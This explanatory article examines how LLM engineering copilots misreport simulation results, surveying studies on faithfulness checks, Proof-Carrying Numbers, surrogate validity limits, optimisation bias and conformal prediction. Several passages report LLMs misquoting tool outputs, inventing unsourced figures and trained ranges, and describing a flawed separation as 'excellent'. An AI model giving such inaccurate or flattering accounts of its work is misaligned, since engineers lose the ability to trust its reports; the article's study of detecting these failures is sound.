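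GPT-5.2 often stopped reading PHREEQC's report. PHREEQC lets a user define a second, shorter output file, and in 60% of runs with the table of contents, GPT-5.2 opened that file but no part of the report. One question asked about the pH of water after adding sulphuric acid. The report gave 2.751, but GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own shorter file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose the option 2.750.

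An error of 0.001 in pH would not harm any plant, but it matters more in these questions because their wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit. A less common but more worrying failure for engineers was that the LLM answered from a different quantity in its own file, such as the logarithm of a chemical activity.

To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued each run twice from that point, once with the report inserted and once with the table of contents. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of these questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

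Telling the copilot to round correctly made no difference, but telling it to answer from the report worked much better. GPT-5.2 then gave the right answer in 98.8% of the runs in which it had seen the right value. Copilot developers can apply this fix with almost no effort by naming one authoritative output for each tool. They can also have the tool return only the requested quantity, at the precision an engineer needs.

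### The right value for the wrong case

An LLM can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong experiment, setting or quantity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this error was much more common than invented numbers in scientific papers written by AI agents. The papers come from a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 research problems and had to submit all their files along with the text.

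The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or had been extracted by mistake. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the result that the paper described. The remaining 53 were unsupported. Of those, 47 were misplaced, meaning that they appeared somewhere in the agent's files but did not come from the result described, and six appeared nowhere in the files. After correction for the sampling method, misplaced values made up 81% of the unsupported numbers.

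Some of the mix-ups could plausibly occur in an engineering report. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another attributed the baseline's score of 0.9992 to the proposed method. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match for that number was in a log file, where it was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

A simple program that searches the files for each number would miss most of the unsupported ones. In the two samples the researchers tested, it accepted 87% and 95% of them. The files contain thousands of values, so even a wrong number usually matches one of them, as 88% of the deliberately wrong numbers did.

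Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter program. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels of matching values in the files, such as column headings. It then repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original number only if it scores better than all of them.

The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were right. Its weakness is that it certifies only about a quarter of all numbers in the papers, and most of the rest are also right. An LLM given the same evidence approved 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, but it also approved 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program certified seven.

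These percentages are a poor guide to how often a copilot mixes up its results, because the agents had worked for hours and left behind huge collections of files, while AgentAM returns a few labelled values per call. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani found no altered values, but they applied that test only to single predictions, not to scans and optimisations. A mix-up seems most likely in those, because their answers list many settings and values side by side.

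### A wrong explanation of a right value

Engineers usually want to know what to change, and the LLM often gives advice that no tool has calculated. One AgentAM user asked for a prediction at 400 W and 800 mm/s. The LLM correctly reported balling and suggested reducing the power or increasing the speed. Neither change can work, because the laser has to move slower than 800 mm/s to avoid a predicted defect. *AgentAM* accurately presents this answer as an example of correctly parsed arithmetic.

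The LLM also got the effect of speed backwards when it explained why it could not meet a request for a long melt pool. It claimed that long pools need a low speed, but in the surrogate, the pool at 300 W lengthens from 493 µm at 800 mm/s to 612 µm at 1,200 mm/s.

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani point out three answers that overstate how safe a setting is. In one, the copilot calls a depth of 142 µm "adequate" at 200 W and 500 mm/s, although it exceeds the powder layer by only 5 µm, less than half the depth surrogate's typical error. The researchers simulated small deviations from an almost identical setting. That setting kept the label Good in 77% of trials with random errors of 2% in power and speed, and in 65% with an additional 5% error in the predicted shape of the melt pool.

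Another answer described a setting as "comfortably in the middle" of the user's specified laser energy range and claimed that this protected against process drift. The setting was in the middle of that range, but the power was at the lower edge of the range the surrogate was trained on, and the melt pool was close to lack of fusion. Neither of these depends on the user's energy limits.

A tool that returns the margin removes one reason for such guesses. AgentAM's optimiser with margins reports how far a setting is from each threshold and which threshold is nearest. The LLM can then quote 15.3 µm instead of choosing an adjective, though it could still call that margin generous.

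### A formula for faithfulness

An answer is faithful if its values agree with those the tools returned, whether or not those values are physically right. Rojas and colleagues define a score for this:

Faith = (1/K) Σₖ 1[ |rₖ − zₖ| ≤ εₖ ]

K is the number of values in the answer, rₖ is a reported value and zₖ is the corresponding value from the tool. The bracket counts as 1 if the two differ by no more than the tolerance εₖ, and 0 otherwise. The tolerance depends on the quantity. For power grids, the researchers suggest 1% for the flow through a line and one cent for a cost. An answer with nine of its ten values within tolerance scores 0.9.

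To use the formula, someone must first pair each reported value with the right tool value. This pairing is the hard part in a written answer, as the misplaced numbers in the AI-written papers show. A program that pairs each number with the closest value in the tool's output will score a misplaced value as fully correct.

Omissions don't lower the score either, so an answer could leave out the one voltage that exceeds its limit and still score 1. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani therefore checked separately whether AgentAM's answers contained everything the user had asked for, and found all 1,025 required items across 495 runs. The formula also ignores words such as "adequate", because they have no zₖ.

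The second measure that Rojas and colleagues propose is the safe-failure rate:

SFR = Pr[ abstain | verification fails ]

The rate is the share of failed checks after which the system withholds its numbers and explains what went wrong. A check can fail because the result breaks a physical limit or because the answer misquotes the result. If 20 answers fail and the system withholds the numbers from 18, the rate is 90%, and the other two answers reach the user with their numbers. A system that never gives numbers would score 100%, so the rate means little without the share of requests that received a useful answer.

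### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a way to check values before they appear on the screen. Solatorio works at the World Bank and designed the protocol for statistics, but it can handle any structured data. It works as follows:

1. A data source returns each value as a claim, a record with its own identifier. The record also contains the quantity, what or whom it describes, the date, the unit and the exact value.
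2. The LLM writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag with the identifier of the claim it comes from.
3. A program looks up that claim and compares the two values under a fixed policy. The policy can demand an exact match, or allow rounding, abbreviations such as K for thousand, or a tolerance if the text includes a word like "about".
4. The display marks a number as verified if it passes and flags it if it fails. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

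In Solatorio's example, a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The World Bank's data give 5.69201612823412%, and the LLM writes 5.69%. The example requires an exact match, so the display adds a warning. Accepting values rounded to two decimals would be a more sensible policy here.

A suitable rounding rule would also have caught the pH mistake. Rounded to three decimals, 2.75065 becomes 2.751, so the program would have flagged the answer 2.750. A rule that is too coarse lets errors through. As Solatorio defines it, the program rounds both numbers before comparing them, so if it rounded to whole numbers, it would accept 6.4% as well as 6% for the growth rate.

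Writing "verified" or a tick doesn't let the LLM mark its own numbers as checked, because the display program adds the marks after its own check. An answer guard can work without the LLM doing anything extra, but this protocol depends on the LLM tagging its numbers. Solatorio says LLMs did this reasonably often in early experiments, but gives no figures. The protocol does not yet cover values that the LLM derives from several claims, such as a percentage difference between two settings.

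Users could also take the mark to mean that the surrogate's prediction is correct. It means only that the number matches the data source, so a wrong prediction would be marked too.

### Two scan results, swapped

AgentAM's examples include two scans that would be easy to confuse. The first holds the laser power at 300 W and varies the speed. The least spatter within the defect-free range is 66,239 µm³, at 533 mm/s. The second holds the speed at 600 mm/s and varies the power, and the least spatter is 69,297 µm³, at 330 W. The LLM reported both results correctly, but a later answer comparing the two settings could still swap the spatter values.

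| Check | Result for the swapped answer |
|---|---|
| Does each number occur somewhere in the tool outputs? | Passes |
| Faithfulness score, pairing each number with the closest tool value | 1 (passes) |
| Faithfulness score, pairing by power and speed, 1% tolerance | 0 (fails) |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers, with each tag still next to its own setting | Flags both numbers |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers, with each tag moved along with its number | Marks both as verified |
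| Does each number match its quantity, inputs and tool call? | Fails |

The two values differ by less than 5%, so a tolerance of 5% would let the swap through even with the right pairing.

Proof-Carrying Numbers can fail here because its program compares a number only with the claim named in the tag. If the LLM writes 69,297 after "300 W and 533 mm/s" and tags it with the claim from the second scan, the values match. The claim would contain the correct power and speed, but the program doesn't compare them with the ones in the sentence.

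The last check in the table needs a record for every result. For the first scan, the record would contain the tool call, the quantity (spatter volume in µm³), the inputs (300 W and 533 mm/s) and the value (66,239). A program would find the power and speed that the answer pairs with 69,297, look up the record for those inputs and reject the answer because the recorded value is different.

Finding the right power and speed in free text is error-prone, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' cautious approach to a similar problem left most numbers uncertified. A copilot can avoid this search by building its tables from the records. The LLM would choose which results to show, and fixed code would print each value with its inputs. Numbers in the surrounding sentences would still need to be checked.

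In this example the swap would do little harm, because an engineer looking for the least spatter would choose 330 W and 600 mm/s and get only 4.6% more spatter than at the other setting. Swapping the defect labels could be much worse. The lowest spatter in the second scan is 51,152 µm³, at 200 W, where the surrogate predicts lack of fusion. If the LLM labeled that setting Good, the engineer would print a part whose layers don't bond, even if every number in the answer were right. The check therefore has to cover the labels as well as the numbers.

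## When is the surrogate's own answer wrong?

The checks in the previous section compare a copilot's answer with what its tools returned, so they cannot catch a wrong prediction by the surrogate.

### Settings that the data do not cover

A surrogate still returns a number when its inputs are outside the range it was trained on. AgentAM's polynomials would give a depth for 2,000 W just as they would for 200 W, but at 2,000 W the fourth-power terms would dominate the result, and those terms were not fitted to any simulation at that power.

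In *Learnable Composition for Neural Operators*, Chen, Zhang and Deng (2026) trained neural networks to predict the pressure of a fluid seeping through a porous material, then tested them on a domain more than five times as long on each side. Three conventional networks had relative errors of 59% to 90%, and a network designed for such changes had an error of 13%. Adding 16 simulations of the larger domain to the training data reduced the error to about 20% for the best conventional network and 7% for the specially designed one.

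Checking each input against its own minimum and maximum catches only some of these cases. Suppose the test data for an engine include only low speeds with little fuel and high speeds with a lot of fuel. A low speed with a lot of fuel passes both range checks, although no test was run near it. According to *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020), industrial process data usually have gaps of this kind.

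A stricter limit is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every data point. In an engine design problem in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021), separate limits on fuel and speed allowed solutions where the network generalised poorly, while the convex hull kept solutions close to the data. However, the true optimum may lie outside the hull.

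The hull can also contain regions without data, for instance where simulations failed, so staying inside it doesn't guarantee a good prediction. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) lists two alternatives: a classifier that learns the shape of the region the data cover, and a penalty that grows with the distance to the nearest data.

AgentAM is an easy case. Its 279 tracks fill nearly all of a grid with 10 powers and 29 speeds, so one range for power and one for speed describe the data well. Nobody could cover a plant model with 20 inputs this densely, since even ten values of each input would require 10²⁰ simulations.

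### Missing inputs and ageing equipment

Some conditions affect the result but aren't inputs to the surrogate. In AgentAM, these include powder size, atmosphere and powder layer thickness, which are fixed at the values used in the simulations. If a workshop spread its powder 150 µm thick instead of 137 µm, the server could still label a melt pool 142 µm deep as Good, although the pool would not reach through the layer. The simulations also cover only single tracks, so they leave out the heat that builds up when the laser melts one track next to another.

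A plant can also change after engineers fit the surrogate. Deposits can build up in a heat exchanger, or a pump can wear, so that the same settings produce different temperatures. The inputs may all stay within the trained range, in which case a range check won't detect the change. Someone has to compare the surrogate's predictions with what the plant does.

*Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* (Athe, Lin and Dinh, 2024) describes a component that makes this comparison in a system that advises the operators of a sodium-cooled reactor. Neural networks estimate the reactor's state and forecast the effect of each recommended action. After the operator acts, the discrepancy checker tests whether the reactor is moving towards the forecast state and raises an alert if it isn't. The researchers tested new versions of the checker in isolation, without a plant or a simulator,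 so their results don't show how quickly it would detect a worn pump.

### Predictions that break physical laws

A physics solver has conservation laws built into its equations. A neural surrogate is usually trained only to reduce its average difference from the solver's results, so its predictions can still violate those laws slightly. For example, it might predict flows of 6.2 and 4.1 kg/s out of a separator that receives a steady 10 kg/s, a total of 10.3 kg/s. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, so an operator who asks about only one of them can't spot the problem.

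Errors can also accumulate when a surrogate forecasts in steps and uses each output as the next input. Chen and colleagues tested this on air flowing around a wing section that tilts up and down. For motions faster than those in the training data, the three conventional networks had errors of 1.4% to 3.1% after one step and 42% to 49% after 20, when their flow fields contained "unphysical patterns". The errors also reached 39% to 45% for motions within the trained range, so most of this growth came from the repeated steps.

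The accuracy of the flow field was a poor guide to the accuracy of lift and drag. Errors in these forces were roughly three to ten times the size of the forces themselves, partly because the true forces were small. The network with the most accurate flow field after 20 steps was one of the two worst at predicting forces. A copilot that quotes one accuracy figure for the whole surrogate could therefore badly mislead an engineer who asks about lift.

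### Verdicts near a threshold

Small errors matter most where a fixed rule turns a predicted number into a label. AgentAM's labels differ from the simulations' labels for 16 of the 279 tracks, and all 16 are near a threshold. Its 94.3% agreement is therefore an average over many easy settings and a few hard ones. Across all 279 tracks, about one in ten of those it labels Good has a defect according to the simulation.

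The threshold may be wrong too. AgentAM's keyhole limit, a depth of 1.25 times the width, comes from experiments with a nickel alloy, not SS316L steel. Published limits for when keyhole pores begin to form range from 1.0 to 2.2. When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani raised the limit from 1.0 to 1.5, the share of the trained range labelled Good rose from 6% to 29%. They conclude that a manufacturer must calibrate this limit on printed parts before using the recommended settings in production.

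For example, when asked for a deep melt pool, the copilot suggested 300 W and 534 mm/s, where the surrogate predicts a pool 1.11 times as deep as it is wide. This setting is labelled Good if the limit on the depth-to-width ratio is 1.25, but a keyhole if the limit is 1.0. A more accurate surrogate wouldn't help here, because the label would still depend on the limit even if the predicted shape were exactly right.

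### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

An optimiser looks for an extreme, which is usually next to a limit, whereas an engineer who asks about a particular setting may pick one anywhere in the trained range. In AgentAM, spatter falls as the laser delivers less energy, but with too little energy the melt pool becomes too shallow, which causes lack of fusion. The defect-free setting with the least spatter therefore tends to lie right next to the lack-of-fusion threshold. Of 17 optimisation requests that Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani analysed, 12 led to a melt pool within 10 µm of that threshold. In 10 of the 17, the power or speed was within 5% of the edge of the trained range.

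Optimisation also favours settings whose prediction errors make them look good. Suppose 100 settings all produce exactly 100 units of spatter, and the surrogate's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 units. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 75 on average. An engineer who chose that setting would expect about a quarter less spatter and get no reduction. Neighbouring settings in a real surrogate share much of their error, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

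*HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing components for high-frequency chips, describes an "optimization illusion" in which the surrogate predicts well on test data and the search finds a design that seems to meet its target almost exactly, but the electromagnetic solver shows that the design misses it. *Beyond the training set* (2023) tracks the same process in protein design. As the search proceeds, the predicted scores and the errors both rise, and most of the late designs lack basic features of a working protein.

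One remedy is to train the surrogate on the kind of settings the optimiser will try. Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour (2026) did this in *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*. Their surrogate predicts an oil well's total production from a plan of about 20 pressures over time. Lower pressure draws out more oil at first but lets fractures in the rock close. The researchers could run only about 50 to 150 simulations, so they replaced their early, noisy training plans with smoother ones that resembled the optimiser's.

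The researchers ran the optimised plans through the full simulator, which agreed with the surrogate to within a few percent of total production. The larger discrepancies were mainly in plans near the edge of the training data. This kind of training only works if the researchers can guess roughly where the optimiser will go.

Adding simulations only where the predictions look best can find a good setting quickly but leave the surrogate less accurate across the full range. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani compared several ways of choosing which tracks to simulate. Always choosing the defect-free track with the lowest predicted spatter found a near-optimal setting after a median of 30 simulations, compared with 67.5 for evenly spread simulations. But after 100 simulations, it had produced the least accurate defect map of the methods compared, because it kept sampling one corner of the range.

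### What 3.8 µm of margin is worth

One of AgentAM's example requests is for defect-free settings between 200 and 400 W with low spatter. In a fine search, the setting with the least spatter is 200 W and 502 mm/s. Its predicted depth is 140.8 µm, only 3.8 µm above the lack-of-fusion threshold of 137 µm. AgentAM's optimiser with margins keeps the power at 200 W and slows the laser to 456 mm/s, which gives a margin of 18.7 µm.

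The depth surrogate's typical error of 8.5% is a standard deviation, measured on simulations left out of the fitting. If the errors are normally distributed and too high as often as too low, the chance that a full simulation would show too shallow a pool is

P(depth < 137 µm) = Φ((137 − d) / 0.085d)

where d is the predicted depth in µm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

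| | 502 mm/s | 456 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted depth | 140.8 µm | 155.7 µm |
| Standard deviation of the error | 12.0 µm | 13.2 µm |
| Chance that the simulated pool is too shallow | 38% | 8% |
| Predicted spatter | 55,523 µm³ | 58,467 µm³ |

With the safer setting, there is 5.3% more spatter and the laser moves 9% slower. Most engineers would presumably accept that if the copilot showed them both columns. The 5.3% is uncertain because spatter is the quantity AgentAM predicts least accurately.

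The calculation covers only errors in depth. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani ran a broader test. They varied each recommended setting 1,000 times and counted how often it kept the label Good. The 502 mm/s setting kept the label 77% of the time, or 65% when they also added errors in the predicted melt pool shape. For the 456 mm/s setting, the figures were 100% and 98%. The table shows the medians over all 17 requests.

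| Simulated disturbance | Least spatter | With margins |
|---|---|---|
| 2% variation in power and speed | 94% | 100% |
| 3% variation in power and speed | 85% | 98% |
| 2% variation, plus 5% error in the predicted shape | 80% | 96% |
| 2% variation, plus the surrogate's measured errors in shape | 72% | 91% |

The last row is the most realistic, because the surrogate's measured errors are larger than the assumed 5%. Even with margins, the typical recommendation loses its Good label in about one trial in eleven. The margins also increased spatter more in other requests than in this one, by a median of 39.8% where they changed the recommended setting.

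A larger margin can be less safe. When the researchers required more than 30 µm of extra depth, the optimiser switched to a setting near the keyhole threshold, and the share of trials that stayed Good fell from about 96% to 90–92%.

The test is weakest at the edge of the data. Without further limits, AgentAM's lowest-spatter setting has a power of 160 W, the minimum of the trained range, so about half of the random variations around it fall below that range. *Golem* (2021), which describes a method for finding settings that tolerate such variation, identifies this as a general problem. Robustness at the boundary depends on what happens beyond it, which data from inside the range can't show. AgentAM's optimiser with margins stays 5% away from the edge, but the test can't show whether that is enough.

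All these percentages also come from simulations rather than printed metal, and Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani assumed the 2% variation instead of measuring it on a printer. The results support choosing 456 over 502 mm/s but don't establish how many printed tracks would be sound.

### Estimating the error of a single prediction

The 8.5% figure is an average over all tracks. An engineer would rather know the likely error at the setting they are asking about, which AgentAM's tools don't yet report. Three methods are commonly used to estimate it.

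An ensemble is a group of surrogates fitted to the same problem with different random starting points. Where data are plentiful, they tend to agree, and where data are sparse, they diverge. Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025) used ensembles in *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* to predict the point at which a reactor's fuel rods suddenly transfer heat much less well. Each of the M networks returns a prediction μₘ and an estimate σₘ² of the noise in the data. With μ̄ as the average prediction, the total variance is

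σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The standard deviation of the networks' predictions measures how much they disagree. If three networks predict depths of 138, 141 and 150 µm, the average is 143 µm and the standard deviation is 5.1 µm. All three depths are above 137 µm, but the standard deviation is almost as large as the 6 µm by which the average exceeds that value.

Disagreement also shows where new simulations would help. When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani chose tracks on which 15 versions of the surrogate disagreed most, the defect map was 94.1% accurate after 50 simulations, compared with 92.6% for evenly spread tracks. But the networks in an ensemble can share the same mistake if they are trained on the same data. If every simulation used the wrong powder thickness, all the networks would give similar wrong answers.

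A Gaussian process predicts a value from nearby data points and gives the closest ones the most weight. It also returns a variance, which grows with the distance to the data. In the simplest case, with one exact data point at distance r,

variance = s² (1 − e^(−r²/ℓ²))

where s² is the variance far from any data and ℓ is the distance over which the output typically changes. The variance is zero at the data point, 63% of its maximum at distance ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. Engineers normally estimate ℓ from the data as well. If the melt pool changes gradually in the data but abruptly just outside them, ℓ will be too large and the variance too small.

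Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, point out that neither ensembles nor Gaussian processes give a practically useful guarantee on their error estimates. Both can still rank settings from more to less certain, but a reported error of 5 µm may not match the size of the actual errors.

Conformal prediction, the third method, does provide a guarantee, and it works with any surrogate. In its simplest form, the engineer sets aside n simulations that played no part in the fitting and records how far the surrogate's prediction ŷ is from each result y. For a chance α of being wrong, the interval is

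C(x) = [ŷ(x) − q, ŷ(x) + q]

where q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n errors |yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ)|. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The guarantee is

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are 19 such simulations and the engineer wants 90% certainty. Then q is the 18th smallest error, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 20 µm, the interval for the 502 mm/s setting runs from 120.8 to 160.8 µm. It includes depths below the 137 µm threshold, so the copilot shouldn't call the setting Good without a warning. The interval for the 456 mm/s setting starts at 135.7 µm, just below the threshold.

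The guarantee assumes that the new setting comes from the same source as the 19 others. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are sorted by size, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18 in 20, or 90%. This is an average over many settings, so the intervals can still fail often near the keyhole threshold.

### Why the guarantee fails for an optimiser's choice

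An optimiser uses the surrogate's predictions to choose its recommended setting, so that setting doesn't come from the same source as the others. Suppose the surrogate overestimates the depth by more than 20 µm at five of 100 settings. A random choice would pick one of those five 5% of the time. A search for the least spatter could pick one far more often, because an overestimated depth lets a low-energy setting pass as Good. The surrogate's error at the recommended setting is then likely to be among the largest, and the counting argument no longer holds.

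Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift and correct for it with weights. Each data point x counts in proportion to

v(x) = p̃(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of x in the original sampling and p̃(x) the probability that the design procedure would choose it. The weights restore the guarantee, but only if the engineer knows both probabilities. This suits a procedure that draws its designs at random, with better predictions more likely. A search like AgentAM's, which always returns the single best setting, gives almost every other setting a probability of zero. The calculation then has hardly any errors left to compare, and the interval can become too wide to be useful.

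*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) uses conformal intervals during the search. The optimiser alternates between fitting the surrogate and testing new points, and uses the intervals to avoid points where the surrogate is unreliable. In the paper's tests, the intervals contained the true value considerably more often at the points the optimiser chose.

An option that needs less computation is to give the optimiser a limit on uncertainty. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) adds a validity score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance from the training data. The score can come from ensemble disagreement, conformal intervals or the density of the data. The limit applies only at the operating points that the planned manoeuvres pass through, so the optimiser doesn't reject a good shape because of conditions that never occur. This provides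 no guarantee, but it blocks the most obvious mistakes with almost no extra computation.

### Refusing, clamping or running the full simulation

The software around a surrogate can respond in several ways to a request outside the trained range. The table uses the example of a request for 500 W, which is above AgentAM's maximum of 430 W.

| Response | What the engineer receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
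| Refuse | An error message and the trained range | No prediction |
| Clamp | The prediction for 430 W, with a warning | The answer is for a different setting |
| Escalate | A full simulation at 500 W | Hours of waiting |

Clamping keeps the polynomials from extrapolating, but a request for 500 W then gets the answer for 430 W, which doesn't show how much worse 500 W would be. A request for 5,000 W would get the same answer. Clamping one input also changes every quantity that depends on it. In one run, AgentAM's LLM used a clamped setting to illustrate a point about a laser energy of 0.20 J/mm, but that setting delivered 0.32 J/mm.

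Refusal is the only safe response when there is no nearest value, as with a different alloy. A refusal can also trigger a fallback. In the reactor system that Athe and colleagues describe, a reading outside the trained range prompts an alert and a recommendation to shut down the reactor immediately. One sodium temperature has a trained range of only 380 to 389 °C, so a reading of 390 °C would do this. That may be acceptable for a reactor, but a factory that stopped production for every out-of-range reading would soon disable the check.

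Escalating to the solver gives the engineer an answer for the requested setting, though the solver has its own errors. Escalation suits design work, where someone can wait a few hours. It is also worth using for optimised settings, even inside the trained range, as Valiyev and colleagues did with their well plans. An operator who needs an answer within seconds has to rely on refusal and a safe fallback prepared in advance.

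### The LLM's invented trained ranges

Whichever response a developer chooses, fixed code should do the comparison with the trained range. Athe and colleagues tried using an LLM for this. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on the reactor's rules answered that 385 °C was allowed because the range was 400 to 610 °C. Another version, which could look the rules up, answered that 600 °C did not exceed a limit of 580 °C. GPT-4 with the same rules got both questions right, and newer models probably would too, but comparing two numbers doesn't require an LLM.

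AgentAM's server compares requests with the trained range in code, but the LLM can still misstate that range. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani put ten out-of-range requests to the copilot five times each. In all 50 runs, it disclosed the clamping and reported the values that the server had used. In eight of them, it also misstated the trained range, for example as 160–240 W instead of 160–430 W, or 100–2,000 mm/s instead of 100–1,500 mm/s. An engineer who believed the 160–240 W range would needlessly rule out most of the usable powers.

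The LLM gave wrong ranges because the tool returned the clamped value and a flag but not the trained range. The clamped value gave the LLM one end of the range, and it made up the other. AgentAM's answer guard wouldn't have caught this, because a tool had returned a result. The two LLM judges that scored the answers missed two of the eight wrong ranges, which a text search later found.

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added the trained range to the output of every prediction tool and repeated the 50 runs. Every answer now included the range, and it was always correct. The typical response time stayed at 5.8 seconds.

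## Does a full physics solver make the advice correct?

Using a full physics solver instead of a surrogate removes one source of error from a copilot's advice, the difference between the surrogate and the simulation it approximates. If the LLM only passes a request to the solver and copies the result, the numbers shouldn't depend on which LLM is used.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) tested this on power grids. Its system, from Argonne National Laboratory, is not the Grid-Mind that gave the 127 MW answer. When a user types "solve 118", the LLM calls pandapower, an open-source solver, which finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand on the standard 118-bus test grid. All six LLMs, from GPT-5 Nano to Claude 4 Sonnet, had a 100% success rate.

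This is an easy task for an LLM, because the grid is already stored in the software and the LLM only has to name it. A harder task is to find the lines and transformers whose failure would strain the rest of the grid most. Five LLMs gave the same five components and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed a different component in place of one of the five and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the LLMs' training and reasoning, but they have no reference answer to show which result is right. All six LLMs used the same solver, so the difference must come from the calculations GPT-5 Mini requested or how it read the output.

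Liang and colleagues judged the answers of their own chemical-plant assistant, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.0. They asked it to summarise an existing model of a column that separates methanol from water. The assistant read 356 of the model's 2,006 variables and reported 24 of them, all correctly. They then asked for methanol more than 95% pure. The assistant tried several reflux ratios (the amount of condensed vapour returned to the column, relative to the amount drawn off) and checked the simulator's result each time. It chose 1.45, which gave 95.1% purity and required 6.1% more heating.

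### Figures that no solver produced

In the same conversation, the LLM made several claims that did not come from the simulator. It claimed that preheating the feed with the hot water leaving the column would typically save 15–25% of the energy, whereas Liang and colleagues expect it to save 2–5% of the heating. The LLM also called the feed's position in the column optimal without trying another, and justified the purer methanol by citing a 10–15% price premium without a source.

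The LLM's arithmetic was also unreliable, even when it used correct values. It gave the column's total energy use as 20.6 MJ per hour, but the simulator's figures of 10,500 kJ/s for heating and 10,091 kJ/s for cooling add up to 20.6 MJ per second. The LLM's figure was too low by a factor of 3,600.

Of the LLM's 11 suggestions for improving the plant, Liang and colleagues rated three very good, four good but incomplete, three irrelevant and one potentially misleading. These ratings are mostly about the ideas. For example, they rated preheating the feed with the hot water very good, even though the savings figure was several times too high.

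When the LLM built a column model itself, it tried to set the methanol product flow to 5 kg/s, although the feed contained about 6.4 kg/s of methanol. The simulator calculates the product flow and doesn't accept it as an input, but the LLM continued without detecting the error, and the model still showed as solved. After a person switched the column to its rigorous calculation, the methanol product was 99.49% pure and the water product 89.68%. The LLM called this "excellent separation performance", but those figures imply that about 0.73 kg/s of methanol, more than a tenth of the methanol in the feed, leaves with the water.

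### Models that run and are wrong

A solver calculates the consequences of whatever model it receives. If the LLM enters aluminium for a steel part, the solver correctly calculates how an aluminium part would bend. It stops only if an input breaks the solver's input rules or the calculation fails.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often LLMs write models that run but are wrong. In its benchmark, MecEng, an LLM reads a description of a mechanism, such as a double pendulum, and writes a simulation of it for the solver Exudyn. A program then compares the motion, connections and parameters with those in an expert's model. Each LLM attempted 1,000 rigid-body tasks. The table includes the eight best open-weight LLMs and two proprietary ones.

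| | Simulation did not finish | Finished, but the motion was wrong | Finished, but failed at least one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight best open-weight LLMs (average) | 9.9% | 12.6% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 7.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 8.3% |

The last column includes everything counted in the column before it, plus simulations that moved correctly but contained a wrong parameter, or for which the LLM had initially selected too few components. The share that was mechanically wrong therefore lies between the values in the two columns.

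The better LLMs fail less often, but almost none of their failures produce an error message. An engineer who relied on error messages would notice 37% of the open-weight models' failures and about 3% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

In five of the open-weight models, about a fifth of the parameter errors were in the positions of connection points, another fifth in masses and moments of inertia, and another fifth in joints and springs. Most inertia errors came from the LLM treating a body as the wrong shape. None of these errors stops a solver from running. The benchmark compares motion strictly, so some of the errors it counts may be too small to matter. But its descriptions specify every dimension and load, which engineers' requests often don't.

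Results were worse when the LLM also had to create the shape of a flexible part, such as a wind turbine tower. Claude Opus 4.8 got 65.4% of these machines right, and GPT-5.2 got 59.6%.

### False methane depletion

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a single project in detail. A researcher with no experience of the process or of the solver, MOOSE, used GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate methane flowing through a hot tube and depositing graphene, a one-atom layer of carbon, on copper foil. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, neither assistant produced one that converged (whose repeated calculations settled on a solution). Building the model in six stages worked but led to two kinds of error.

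Chiang and He call a simulation a false summit if it converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. One example concerned how the gas carries methane. The gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 K, so it expands about fourfold and speeds up. The equation therefore has to include the gas density ρ:

correct: ∇·(ρuY) = ρu·∇Y + Y∇·(ρu)

used by both LLMs: ∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y∇·u

Here u is the velocity, Y is methane's share of the gas by mass, and ∇· measures the net flow out of a point. In a steady flow, as much gas enters each point as leaves it, so ∇·(ρu) is zero and the last term of the correct version disappears. But ∇·u is about 100 per second where the gas expands, so the last term of the LLMs' version removes methane even where no reaction consumes it.

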